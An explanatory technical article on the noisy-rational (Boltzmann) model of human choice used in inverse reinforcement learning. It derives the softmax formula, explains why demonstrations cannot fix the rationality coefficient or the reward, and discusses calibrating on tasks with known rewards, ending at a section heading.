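# Testing the noisy-rational model of human demonstrators against real human choices

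## The noisy-rational model and what it assumes about people

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from a record of their behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 as the reverse of reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes down a goal and an algorithm finds behaviour that serves it. The goal is often hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg, for example, but many people can demonstrate how to make one. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic and distance against factors such as hills, safety and scenery.

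Any method that infers people's preferences from their choices needs a model of how people choose. A driver on the slow road may like the view or may have missed a turn, so the trip is weak evidence about the driver's tastes without an assumption about how often drivers miss turns. The usual model is the noisy-rational model, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality or softmax choice. It assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones, and one parameter sets how noisy their choices are.

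### Where the model enters the inference

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state and represents what the person wants. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

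The value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then carrying on. If the person carries on perfectly, Q satisfies Bellman's equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b)

That is the reward now, plus the discounted value of the best action b in whatever state comes next.

In inverse reinforcement learning the reward is the unknown. The data D are demonstrations, recorded sequences of states and actions in which a person performs the task. Bayes' rule turns them into beliefs about the reward:

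P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) × P(r)

P(r) is the prior, how plausible each reward function was beforehand. P(D | r) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward r would have produced this record. All the assumptions about how people choose are in the likelihood. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rest of the method works with any likelihood, and lists as one alternative a person who acts rationally apart from sparse deviations. In practice, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), most algorithms assume either perfect choice or one of two versions of noisy rationality, which differ in how they compute Q.

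### Three forms of the formula

Applied to single actions, the model reads

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

with the sum running over every action available in s. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best one. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of these probabilities, one factor per step. Ramachandran and Amir used this form in the original Bayesian method of 2007, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the same product.

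Applied to whole trajectories, it reads

P(ξ) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ exp(β r(ξ′))

where ξ is a complete path through the task, r(ξ) is the reward it collects, and the sum covers every path the person could have taken. This is the form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008.

With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to a logistic curve in the difference between them:

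P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Language model developers use it to learn from people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as one formula with different choice sets, the options the model assumes the person was choosing among. In a comparison, the experimenter shows the person both options. In a demonstration, the choice set is implicit, and the analyst has to assume that the person considered every possible trajectory. The formula also covers less obvious evidence, such as someone switching a robot off, which it treats as choosing that over letting the robot continue. Jeon and colleagues concede that an implicit choice set is risky, because nobody observes it and a wrong guess about it can make the inference wrong.

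For example, a commuter choosing between three routes home values the motorway at 10, the river road at 9 and the hill road at 6. At β = 1, the exponentials, scaled so that the best route's is 1, are 1, 0.37 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum gives choice probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. At β = 0.25, the probabilities are about 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17.

The model can also be used in reverse, to infer preferences from choices. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the commuter values the motorway at 10 and the river road at 9, or the other way round. If the commuter then takes the river road, an observer who assumes β = 1 should be 73% confident that the commuter prefers it, while one who assumes β = 0.25 should be only 56% confident. If the commuter takes the river road three days in a row, these figures rise to 95% and 68%. Both observers see the same trips, so the difference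 comes entirely from how much noise they assume.

### Optimal and soft values

The action form leaves open which Q goes into the exponent. Bajgar and colleagues use the optimal Q of Bellman's equation, so the person evaluates each action as if they would behave perfectly ever after, and then slips anyway. The "soft" Q replaces the maximum in that equation with a smooth version of it:

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) × (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s′, b))

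The smooth maximum equals the average value the noisy person gets in the next state plus 1/β times the entropy of their choice there, where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Having several good options therefore counts as a benefit in itself. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes another variant, in which the person computes Q under their own noisy policy and so allows for their future mistakes.

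The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose the commuter's three routes start at a fork, and the commuter must first choose between driving to the fork and taking a toll bridge worth 11. This example ignores discounting and the cost of reaching the fork.

| Q in the exponent | Value of the fork, β = 1 | Value of the fork, β = 0.25 | Chance of choosing the fork over the bridge, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
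| Optimal | 10.00 | 10.00 | 44% |
| Soft | 10.33 | 13.06 | 63% |
| Under the noisy policy | 9.68 | 8.95 | 37% |

With the same rewards and the same β, the commuter mostly goes to the fork under the soft version but mostly avoids it under the other two. The trajectory form agrees with the soft version here because three of the four complete paths run through the fork, and each adds its own weight to the probability of going there.

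As a rough psychological defence of the entropy bonus, Skalse and Abate argue that a person of limited ability is presumably less likely to pick a strategy that is very sensitive to mistakes. That seems right for a narrow path beside a cliff, but it fits the fork less well. A commuter who expected to make mistakes would value the fork below 10, while the soft Q is above 10.

### Where the formula comes from

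The exponential has at least three separate origins, and they give different reasons for believing it.

In psychology, Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) proposed an axiom which says, essentially, that the relative chance of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. According to an obituary in Decision Science News, one consequence is the ratio rule, under which each option has a positive strength and its probability of being chosen is that strength divided by the sum of all the strengths.

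Getting from strengths to exponentials requires one more assumption, that the ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on the difference in value. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. Let ψ(d) be the ratio for a difference d. The motorway-to-river ratio times the river-to-hill ratio must equal the motorway-to-hill ratio, so ψ(1) × ψ(3) = ψ(4), and in general ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). In the example, ψ(1), ψ(3) and ψ(4) are about 2.7, 20 and 55.

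The argument needs at least three options. With only two, there is no third ratio to check, and any increasing function of the difference satisfies Luce's axiom, so the axiom gives no particular support to the logistic curve for pairwise comparisons. Pitis also uses the axioms to say how an artificial agent ought to choose, whereas Luce was trying to describe people, and a rule that is attractive for an artificial agent can still be false as a description of people.

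The maximum-entropy derivation assumes that the analyst knows only how far a person's choices fall short on average. Jeon and colleagues imagine a person who "satisfices", Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough, and who falls short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Many probability distributions over the options have that average, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one because it builds in no further information. Maximising −Σ p log p while holding the average reward fixed gives p ∝ exp(β r), where β is the multiplier that enforces the constraint. Each ε corresponds to one β. A commuter who loses 0.32 per trip on average has β = 1, one who loses 1.05 has β = 0.25, and one who loses 1.67 is choosing at random, with β = 0.

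This is a good argument for using the formula as a default when the analyst knows only the average loss, but it is much weaker as evidence about people. If the analyst also knows that the commuter misses the same junction every Tuesday, adding that constraint changes the distribution.

Economists derived the formula in a third way, from random utility. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) contrasts this approach with Luce's. Luce treated individual choice as intrinsically probabilistic, while McFadden treated it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst cannot see. Each option i has utility v_i + ε_i, where v_i is the part the analyst can model and ε_i is a shock known only to the chooser, who picks the option with the highest total.

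The softmax follows if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve whose cumulative probability is exp(−exp(−x)). Option i wins when every other shock ε_j falls below ε_i + v_i − v_j. If we multiply the probabilities of these events together, average over ε_i, and substitute t = exp(−ε_i), we get the integral of exp(−t Σ_j exp(v_j − v_i)) over t from zero to infinity. This equals 1 / Σ_j exp(v_j − v_i), which is the softmax with β = 1. Shocks σ times as large give β = 1/σ.

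According to Pitis, John Yellott proved in 1977 that with three or more options and independent, identically distributed noise, Luce's axiom holds only if the noise is Gumbel. No one seems to have chosen Gumbel noise because it matches the noise in people's choices. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive but defend it because it saves computation, since normally distributed noise gives no closed-form formula for the choice probabilities.

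In Access Magazine, McFadden describes an early test of his version on real commuters. Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco area, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, fitted a choice model and forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. A model can evidently predict the total correctly while being wrong about what individuals care about, which is what inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover.

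In 1987, John Rust extended the model to sequences of decisions in a study of when to replace bus engines. The decision-maker sees a fresh set of Gumbel shocks each period, acts optimally given them, and knows that more will come. Before the shocks arrive, the expected value of the best option is σ log Σ exp(Q/σ). This is the smooth maximum again, so Rust's bus manager and an agent with an entropy bonus have the same soft Q and choice probabilities.

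### Error or unseen preference

The same formula therefore has two different interpretations. Suppose the commuter takes the hill road. If the noise is error, they have lost 4 units of value and might be grateful for a correction. If the noise is unseen preference, the hill road was the best choice that day, perhaps because they had a child to collect, and a correction would do harm. The two interpretations also give different average values. With β = 1, a commuter who makes errors gets 9.68 on average, while one with Gumbel shocks gets 10.33. The difference is a real gain, because the second commuter chooses after seeing what each route offers that day.

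For a single choice, no amount of data can distinguish the two readings. In a sequence of choices, they can predict different behavior if the error-prone commuter plans with the optimal Q, as in the table (44% and 63%). But *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the entropy bonus and the Gumbel shocks give the same structural model even for sequences, so an analyst who uses the soft Q needs something other than choice data to decide between the interpretations. Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, find it unclear why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy.

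### The five claims

All three derivations concern a single choice among options with known values. Applying the formula to demonstrations requires further assumptions about time and about how people arrive at the values, and the derivations do little to support these assumptions. In total, the standard model rests on five assumptions about people.

1. Errors become rarer as they cost more, along a logistic curve. Between two options with a value gap of Δ, the chance of picking the worse one is 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). At β = 1 that is 27% for a gap of 1, 12% for a gap of 2 and 1.8% for a gap of 4, and it keeps falling towards zero. The formula has no place for lapses, which are choices made at random whatever the values.

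2. Adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. The commuter prefers the motorway to the river road by 2.7 to 1 whether or not the hill road is open. The claim is known to fail when the new option nearly duplicates an old one.

3. Errors are independent over time. The likelihood multiplies one factor per decision, as if each slip were a fresh draw. Consider a commuter who would prefer the motorway but does not know it exists, and who takes the river road five days running. At β = 1 the model gives that record a probability of about 0.001, and the observer from the earlier example ends up more than 99% sure that the commuter likes the river road better. Rust's version makes a matching assumption about the shocks, and Rawat and Rust again put it down to computational convenience.

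4. People compute values with correct beliefs and full foresight. Q contains the true transition probabilities and every later consequence, however distant. Economists call the part about beliefs rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust class it as a strong assumption. On the error reading, people evaluate everything correctly and go wrong only at the last step, when they pick.

5. One β holds throughout. It is the same for easy and hard decisions and for the first hour and the last, and often for every person in the dataset. Choices alone cannot separate β from the scale of the reward, so if people in fact become noisier in some situations, the model will tend to conclude that they care less there. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes letting the coefficient vary with the state, on the ground that the mismatch between the standard model and real behaviour is holding back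 robots that work alongside people.

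## Why demonstrations alone cannot fix the noise level

To use the noisy-rational model, an analyst needs a value for β. Two lines of algebra show that the demonstrations cannot supply it, even though they are supposed to reveal the reward. Relaxing the model makes the problem worse, because without any assumption about how people err, any record of behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function, including the exact opposite of the right one.

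### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" to mean at least three things: estimating β, getting the probabilities right (choices the model gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time), and recovering the right reward. Each is possible without the others.

Almost every dataset has a best-fitting β, even when the model fits poorly. For example, a distracted commuter might take the worse of two roads on 10% of trips, however large the value gap. If half the trips involve a gap of 1 and half a gap of 4, the maximum-likelihood estimate is β ≈ 0.76. The model then predicts errors on 32% of the small-gap trips and just under 5% of the large-gap trips, though the actual rate is 10% for both. One can't detect this mismatch from the fitted β alone.

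Well-calibrated predictions do not guarantee a good estimate of the reward either. A forecaster who knows only that the commuter takes the motorway on 72% of days can predict "72%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, yet have learnt nothing about what the commuter wants. Conversely, an observer could work out that the commuter likes the motorway best and the hill road least without knowing how often they make a mistake.

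Whether a system needs the probabilities or the reward depends on its task. A car that has to merge in front of the commuter needs the probabilities, while a navigation app that plans the commuter's route needs the reward.

### Doubling the reward and halving β

In the softmax formula, β and Q appear only as the product βQ. Doubling every reward doubles every Q, because Bellman's equation only adds, averages and maximises rewards, and a factor of two passes straight through all three operations. If β halves at the same time, the exponent becomes (β/2) × 2Q = βQ, and every choice probability stays the same. The smooth maximum in the soft version behaves in the same way:

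(2/β) log Σ_b exp((β/2) × 2Q_soft(s, b)) = 2 × (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s, b))

A commuter who values the three routes at 10, 9 and 6 with β = 1 therefore chooses exactly like one who values them at 20, 18 and 12 with β = 0.5. Both take the motorway on 72% of days, and we could not distinguish them however many trips we observed. Demonstrations can identify the product of β and the reward, but not either factor separately.

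This is consistent with the earlier example, in which an observer who assumed β = 1 drew firmer conclusions than one who assumed β = 0.25. Both observers had already fixed the scale by considering only rewards of 10 and 9 for the two roads.

The ambiguity is often harmless when a machine plans for one person, because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the best plan. It matters when someone has to compare the size of the reward with something else. Suppose the council can keep only one road open, and Ann prefers the motorway while Bob prefers the river road. The council cannot tell from their trips who cares more, because a careful person with mild preferences looks the same as a careless person with strong ones. The usual practice, which van der Laan and colleagues follow, is to set the temperature 1/β to 1 and express rewards in the resulting units, which is a good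 convention but does not measure anyone's rationality.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) addresses the same ambiguity in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes that play follows a quantal response equilibrium, introduced by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1995, in which each player makes softmax choices using values that account for the other player's equally noisy play. The rewards are a weighted sum of known features, and both the weights θ and the temperature τ = 1/β are unknown. If (θ, τ) explains the observed play, so does (kθ, kτ) for any positive k.

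Virk and colleagues solve this problem by assuming that the length of the vector θ is known. Taking logarithms of the choice frequencies turns the equilibrium conditions into linear equations, and least squares then gives the ratio θ/τ. Rescaling this ratio to the assumed length gives θ and τ separately. They prove that the answer is unique exactly when the equations are sufficient to determine every weight and the players do not choose uniformly at random.

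In random simulated games with ten actions per player, a true τ of 2 and 10,000 observed plays, the method's average error in θ was 0.12. A standard method's error was 0.14 with τ set correctly to 2, 0.50 with τ set to 1, and 1.04 with τ set to 4.

The last two figures are large almost entirely because of errors of scale. The true θ had length 1, so halving it produces an error of 0.5 and doubling it an error of 1. The relative weights of the features remain nearly as accurate. The new method derives its estimate of rationality from the assumed length of θ. When Virk and colleagues supplied a wrong length, the estimate of τ was off by the same factor. The method therefore replaces an assumption about rationality with one about length, which is useful if the analyst knows more about the stakes than about how rational the players are.

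### What sequences of choices leave open

Fixing the scale by convention still leaves a good deal undetermined. Economists who work on dynamic discrete choice, the field that grew out of Rust's bus-engine study, have mapped what remains. Their starting point, as Rawat and Rust explain, is the log of the ratio of two choice probabilities. With β set to 1, it is

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

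Choices therefore reveal differences between Q values within a state, but never their level. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S| × |A| rewards to find, and only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent choice probabilities to find them from. One number per state remains free, even for an analyst who knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. For any function h of the state, the reward

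r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

produces the same soft policy as r. An extreme case is the logarithm of the policy itself. An analyst can always declare that the reward for an action is the log of how often the person takes it, and this "reward" fits the behaviour perfectly.

The fork and the toll bridge show what can go wrong. With β = 1 and soft values, the commuter heads for the fork 34% of the time and takes the bridge otherwise. The log-policy reward reproduces every choice with values of −1.09 for setting out towards the fork, −0.41 for the bridge, and −0.33, −1.33 and −4.33 for the three routes beyond the fork.

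Now suppose a landslide blocks the road to the fork on half of all days, and a commuter who meets it gets no further and receives nothing. Under the true rewards, heading for the fork is now worth 5.16, compared with 11 for the bridge, so the commuter should head for the fork about 0.3% of the time. The log-policy reward still predicts 34%. It assigns a small penalty to setting out for the fork and no gain to arriving, so the landslide doesn't change the prediction.

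Some questions can be answered despite this ambiguity. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the log-policy reward gives correct differences in value between policies if the environment stays the same, because the terms in h add the same amount to every policy. Predicting behaviour in a changed environment generally requires more assumptions. A common one is that each state has an "anchor" action whose reward the analyst already knows. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards without worsening the fit.

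In a recent application to people reading serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the option to stop reading as the anchor and set its reward to zero. Zero seems reasonable for closing an app, but it would be much less reasonable for a patient who abandons a treatment.

Another option is to watch the same person in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing a person in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identifies the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the person has the same reward in both environments and chooses by the softmax rule.

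### When the planner is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the softmax rule and ask what an observer can establish from a person's behaviour alone. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, so it can already predict what the person will do in any situation and would learn nothing more by watching. Their argument has three premises.

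**Behaviour is a planner applied to a reward.** A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of a person's skill, bias and confusion. The noisy-rational model with a given β is one such planner.

This premise is harmless as notation, because any policy can be written in this form, but it is more doubtful as a claim about people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. These people may not have had a settled valuation for an observer to discover. If they did not, the observer would still have to decide what to count as their preferences.

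Many planner–reward pairs give the same behaviour. Any reward function fits the person's behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the person's actual policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann list three absurd pairs that exist for every policy:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they happen to do at each moment, and greedily collects it.
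- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they happen to do, and always picks the worst action available.

A fourth reverses both the correct planner and the correct reward. It models the person as wanting the opposite of what they really want and reliably failing to get it.

This premise is mathematically beyond dispute. The only way to resist it is to exclude most of these planners from consideration, which the noisy-rational model does by assumption. A commuter with values of −10, −9 and −6 and a β of −1 would choose exactly like the original one. This is the scale ambiguity again, with a factor of −1. Researchers rule this case out by requiring β to be positive, which is surely right, but they did not learn that from the demonstrations.

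Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a helpful machine adopts, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the evidence.

Simplicity does not favour the intended pair, although scientists usually rely on it to choose among theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three absurd pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so its program is close to that minimum length. The reversed pair's program is only a couple of minus signs longer than the intended pair's.

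This premise depends on which programming language is used to measure program length, since someone could design a language in which the intended pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

A small difference in length can also make a large difference in probability. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The prior could therefore strongly favour the intended pair over its reverse, but only because the language happens to have a shorter expression for "maximise" than for "minimise", which gives little reason to believe anything about people.

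Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify when people err and by how much, including why the social security numbers had a stronger effect on bids for chocolate than for wine. They present this as a conjecture and support it qualitatively, noting that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that a very long search has not found a simple rule. The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion does not depend on it, because simplicity would still fail to pick out the intended pair if it were exactly as simple as the absurd ones.

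Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the script-following person is still as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard absurdities but admit mixtures of them.

A machine will act differently depending on which set of preferences it is given, even if the sets make identical predictions. This kind of ambiguity would not matter in most sciences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the paper, points out that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice.

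One possible solution is to observe a person's reasoning as well as their behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and have calculated that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will probably beat her. Her reasoning uses different information in each case, so observing it could distinguish the two explanations, but only for someone who already knew which parts of the process represented the cards and which represented Bob.

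### Errors that can fit anything

Armstrong and Mindermann leave the reward unknown, but economists found a related problem even where the experimenter sets the payoffs. Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that unless the analyst restricts the errors quite severely, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game (one in which each player picks a strategy once, without seeing the others' picks).

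Suppose, for example, that the commuter takes the hill road, worth 6, on 90% of days, although the motorway is worth 10. An analyst can make the model fit these choices by assuming that the hill road's value includes an error of +5 on 90% of days and −45 on the other 10%. This error averages zero, and it makes the hill road worth 11 on exactly the days when the commuter takes it. In a game, the other players' observed choices determine what each action is worth on average, so the analyst can do the same for each player in turn.

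Economists had been impressed by how well the equilibrium fitted laboratory data. In an earlier version of the paper, Haile and colleagues argued that this fit, as researchers typically measured it, was uninformative.

This criticism does not apply to the softmax model, because it fixes the shape of the errors in advance. With known values of 10, 9 and 6, there is no positive β for which the model predicts that the commuter goes up the hill on 90% of days. But if an analyst keeps loosening the error distribution to improve a poor fit, the model eventually can fit any pattern of choices.

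Various restrictions make the model testable again. If the errors for all options are independent draws from one distribution, the hill road cannot be chosen more often than the motorway, because swapping their errors is equally likely and would put the motorway ahead. Better options must then be chosen more often. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues drop the error distribution and keep only this ranking: options with higher expected payoffs must have higher choice probabilities. Their version assumes very little, so it cannot make precise predictions.

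Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, allow the errors to have almost any distribution but compare several games, on the assumption that the distribution is the same in all of them. The choice probabilities must then satisfy a set of inequalities known as cyclic monotonicity. For two situations with values u₁ and u₂ and choice probabilities π₁ and π₂, the condition is

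Σ_a (π₂(a) − π₁(a)) × (u₂(a) − u₁(a)) ≥ 0

On balance, options that gain value must be chosen more often. If roadworks reduce the value of the motorway from 10 to 8 and nothing else changes, the commuter must not use it more often. With more than two situations, a similar inequality holds around every cycle of situations.

Melo and colleagues applied the test to laboratory data from variants of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. They rejected the model for the pooled data but could not reject it for more than half of the individual participants. Perhaps people differ in how they err, so no single error distribution describes the group. But a test on one person uses much less data, so the individual results are fairly weak evidence for the model.

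### Learning the planner from many tasks

If no one knows the right planner, a machine might be able to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated demonstrators in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They accepted the impossibility result and looked for the weakest assumptions that would get around it.

If a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, data from many tasks give evidence about the same planner. This assumption alone is not enough to identify the reward, because a person who maximises r in every task behaves just like one who minimises −r in every task. An analyst can add the assumption that the true reward is known in some of the tasks, or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

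The tasks were random 14-by-14 mazes with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Six of the twelve demonstrators planned in different ways: one optimally, two with different forms of impatience, one with a short horizon, one with too much confidence in the most likely outcome of a move, and one with too little. The other six planned in the same ways but chose their moves with softmax noise. Shah and colleagues modelled the planner with a neural network and used gradient descent to adjust the network, the reward, or both until they matched the demonstrators' behaviour. They then planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward this plan earned. They also checked how often the learned planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls changed.

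| Model of the demonstrator | Reward earned: optimal demonstrator | Reward earned: optimal planning with softmax noise | Reward earned: average of all twelve | Moves predicted: optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87.3% | 8.5% | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to be noisy-rational | 73.9% | 90.7% | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 62.0% |
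| Network and reward learned together, starting near optimal | 88.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Network and reward learned together, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact soft value iteration, no network | 98.1% | 8.7% | 71.9% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model, mostly because it avoided the severe failures caused by assuming the wrong one.

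The fifth row illustrates the impossibility result. Without the near-optimal start, the system predicted moves better than any other method but learned a useless reward. It earned the same 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the learned reward was unrelated to what they wanted. With the optimal demonstrator, exact soft value iteration predicted only 26% of moves, when guessing among the five available would give 20%, yet it found a reward good enough to earn 98% of the maximum. This is partly because several moves are often equally good, which makes accuracy a harsh measure. Even so, choosing a model by its predictions here would have meant choosing the worst reward in the column.

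Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate neural one. Their evidence is that the exact method earned 98% (last row) and the learned planners about 87% when the demonstrator never erred. But with softmax noise the exact method earned only 8.7%, and its average over all twelve demonstrators is well below that of the learned planners. The 8.7% is surprising because the exact method uses soft value iteration, which is itself a noisy-rational model. One difference is that the simulated demonstrators put the optimal Q in the exponent, while the method assumed the soft Q.

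These results are from 2019 and involve no human data. Neural methods have improved since, but they still depend on assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Kang and colleagues that trains large networks and provably converges on the right solution under suitable conditions. It still assumes softmax choice and needs an anchor action with a known reward.

### Where the missing assumption can come from

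People often agree when they infer someone else's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative and suggest building a minimal set of them into machines. One is that people are usually trying to do well by their own standards, and Shah and colleagues' near-optimal start is a crude version of it. This assumption would exclude the reversed commuter. It helps less with someone who makes the same mistake every day, because a consistent mistake and an unusual taste can both look like competent behaviour.

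The alternative is to use tasks where the reward is known. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving. Researchers can infer the players' beliefs about their chances from where they choose to serve, given a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and some restrictions on the form of those beliefs. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell participants what earns points, which fixes the scale of the reward and makes errors identifiable.

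This approach assumes that people pursue the reward they are given, rather than trying to finish early or avoid boredom. Applying its results to other tasks also requires assuming that people plan and err in the same way there. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task, and so have different biases.

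## Calibrating on tasks where the reward is known

Once the experimenter sets and announces the reward, β is the only unknown in the product βQ, so it is easy to estimate. It is harder to be sure that people pursue the announced reward.

### From points to a value of β

The experimenter starts by writing down a reward function. In a driving game, the motorway might earn 10 points, the river road 9 and the hill road 6. The instructions explain the points, and the participant practises until the controls are familiar. A careful experimenter also pays in proportion to points and checks that the participant has understood, for example by asking which of two routes earns more. The computer then records every choice. Because the experimenter knows the reward and the rules of the game, they can use Bellman's equation to compute the exact value of every action in every state. Finally, they find the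 maximum-likelihood estimate of β, which is the value that gives the recorded choices the highest probability.

For n separate choices c₁ to c_n from the same options, the log-likelihood is

log L(β) = β Σ_i r(c_i) − n log Σ_c exp(β r(c))

The best β is the one at which the model's expected reward equals the participant's average reward, which follows from setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero. If the participant makes 20 trips, 14 on the motorway, 5 on the river road and 1 on the hill road, the average loss is 0.45 points per trip. The model's expected loss is the same at β ≈ 0.74.

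Twenty choices give only a rough estimate of β. The standard error is about 0.28, and if the one trip on the hill road had been on the motorway instead, the estimate would have been 1.22. A participant who never makes a mistake has no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising with β.

In a task with many steps, β can also affect the Q values if the analyst uses soft Q values. The simple rule then no longer applies, but the computer still has to search over only one number.

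### Why payment should fix the reward

Economists have long paid people to have particular preferences. Vernon Smith developed the theory in the 1960s and called it induced value. Smith (1976) argued in *Experimental economics* that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help economists develop and test theories about the wider economy.

The main condition is that people always want more of whatever the experimenter pays them in. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Smith (1980) states that a person given a costless choice between two options that differ only in how much money they yield will always take the one that yields more. In his example, a buyer can redeem q units of a made-up commodity for R(q) dollars and pays a price p for each unit. The buyer earns R(q) − pq, so anyone who likes money should keep buying until the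 next unit would redeem for less than p, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how much the buyer likes money.

Smith's 1982 version adds conditions on the payment, and Healy still teaches them to economics students in *ExpEcon Methods* in 2026. Saliency means that what people earn depends on what they choose. Dominance means that the earnings outweigh anything else they care about in the task, such as avoiding boredom. Privacy means that participants know only their own payoffs, so that envy and generosity do not interfere. Smith also includes parallelism, the precept that laboratory findings hold elsewhere if the relevant conditions are similar, though whether a particular β carries over is an empirical question.

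Induced value was designed for theories in which people choose the best option, which require only the right ranking. The noisy-rational model also requires the right value gaps, because its error rates depend on their size. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of money ranks payments of 10, 9 and 6 in the usual order. But for this person the gap between 9 and 6 is 3.4 times the gap between 10 and 9, compared with 3 times in money. This distortion is probably minor for small payments, but Smith's main condition does not rule it out.

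### Calibration with simulated people

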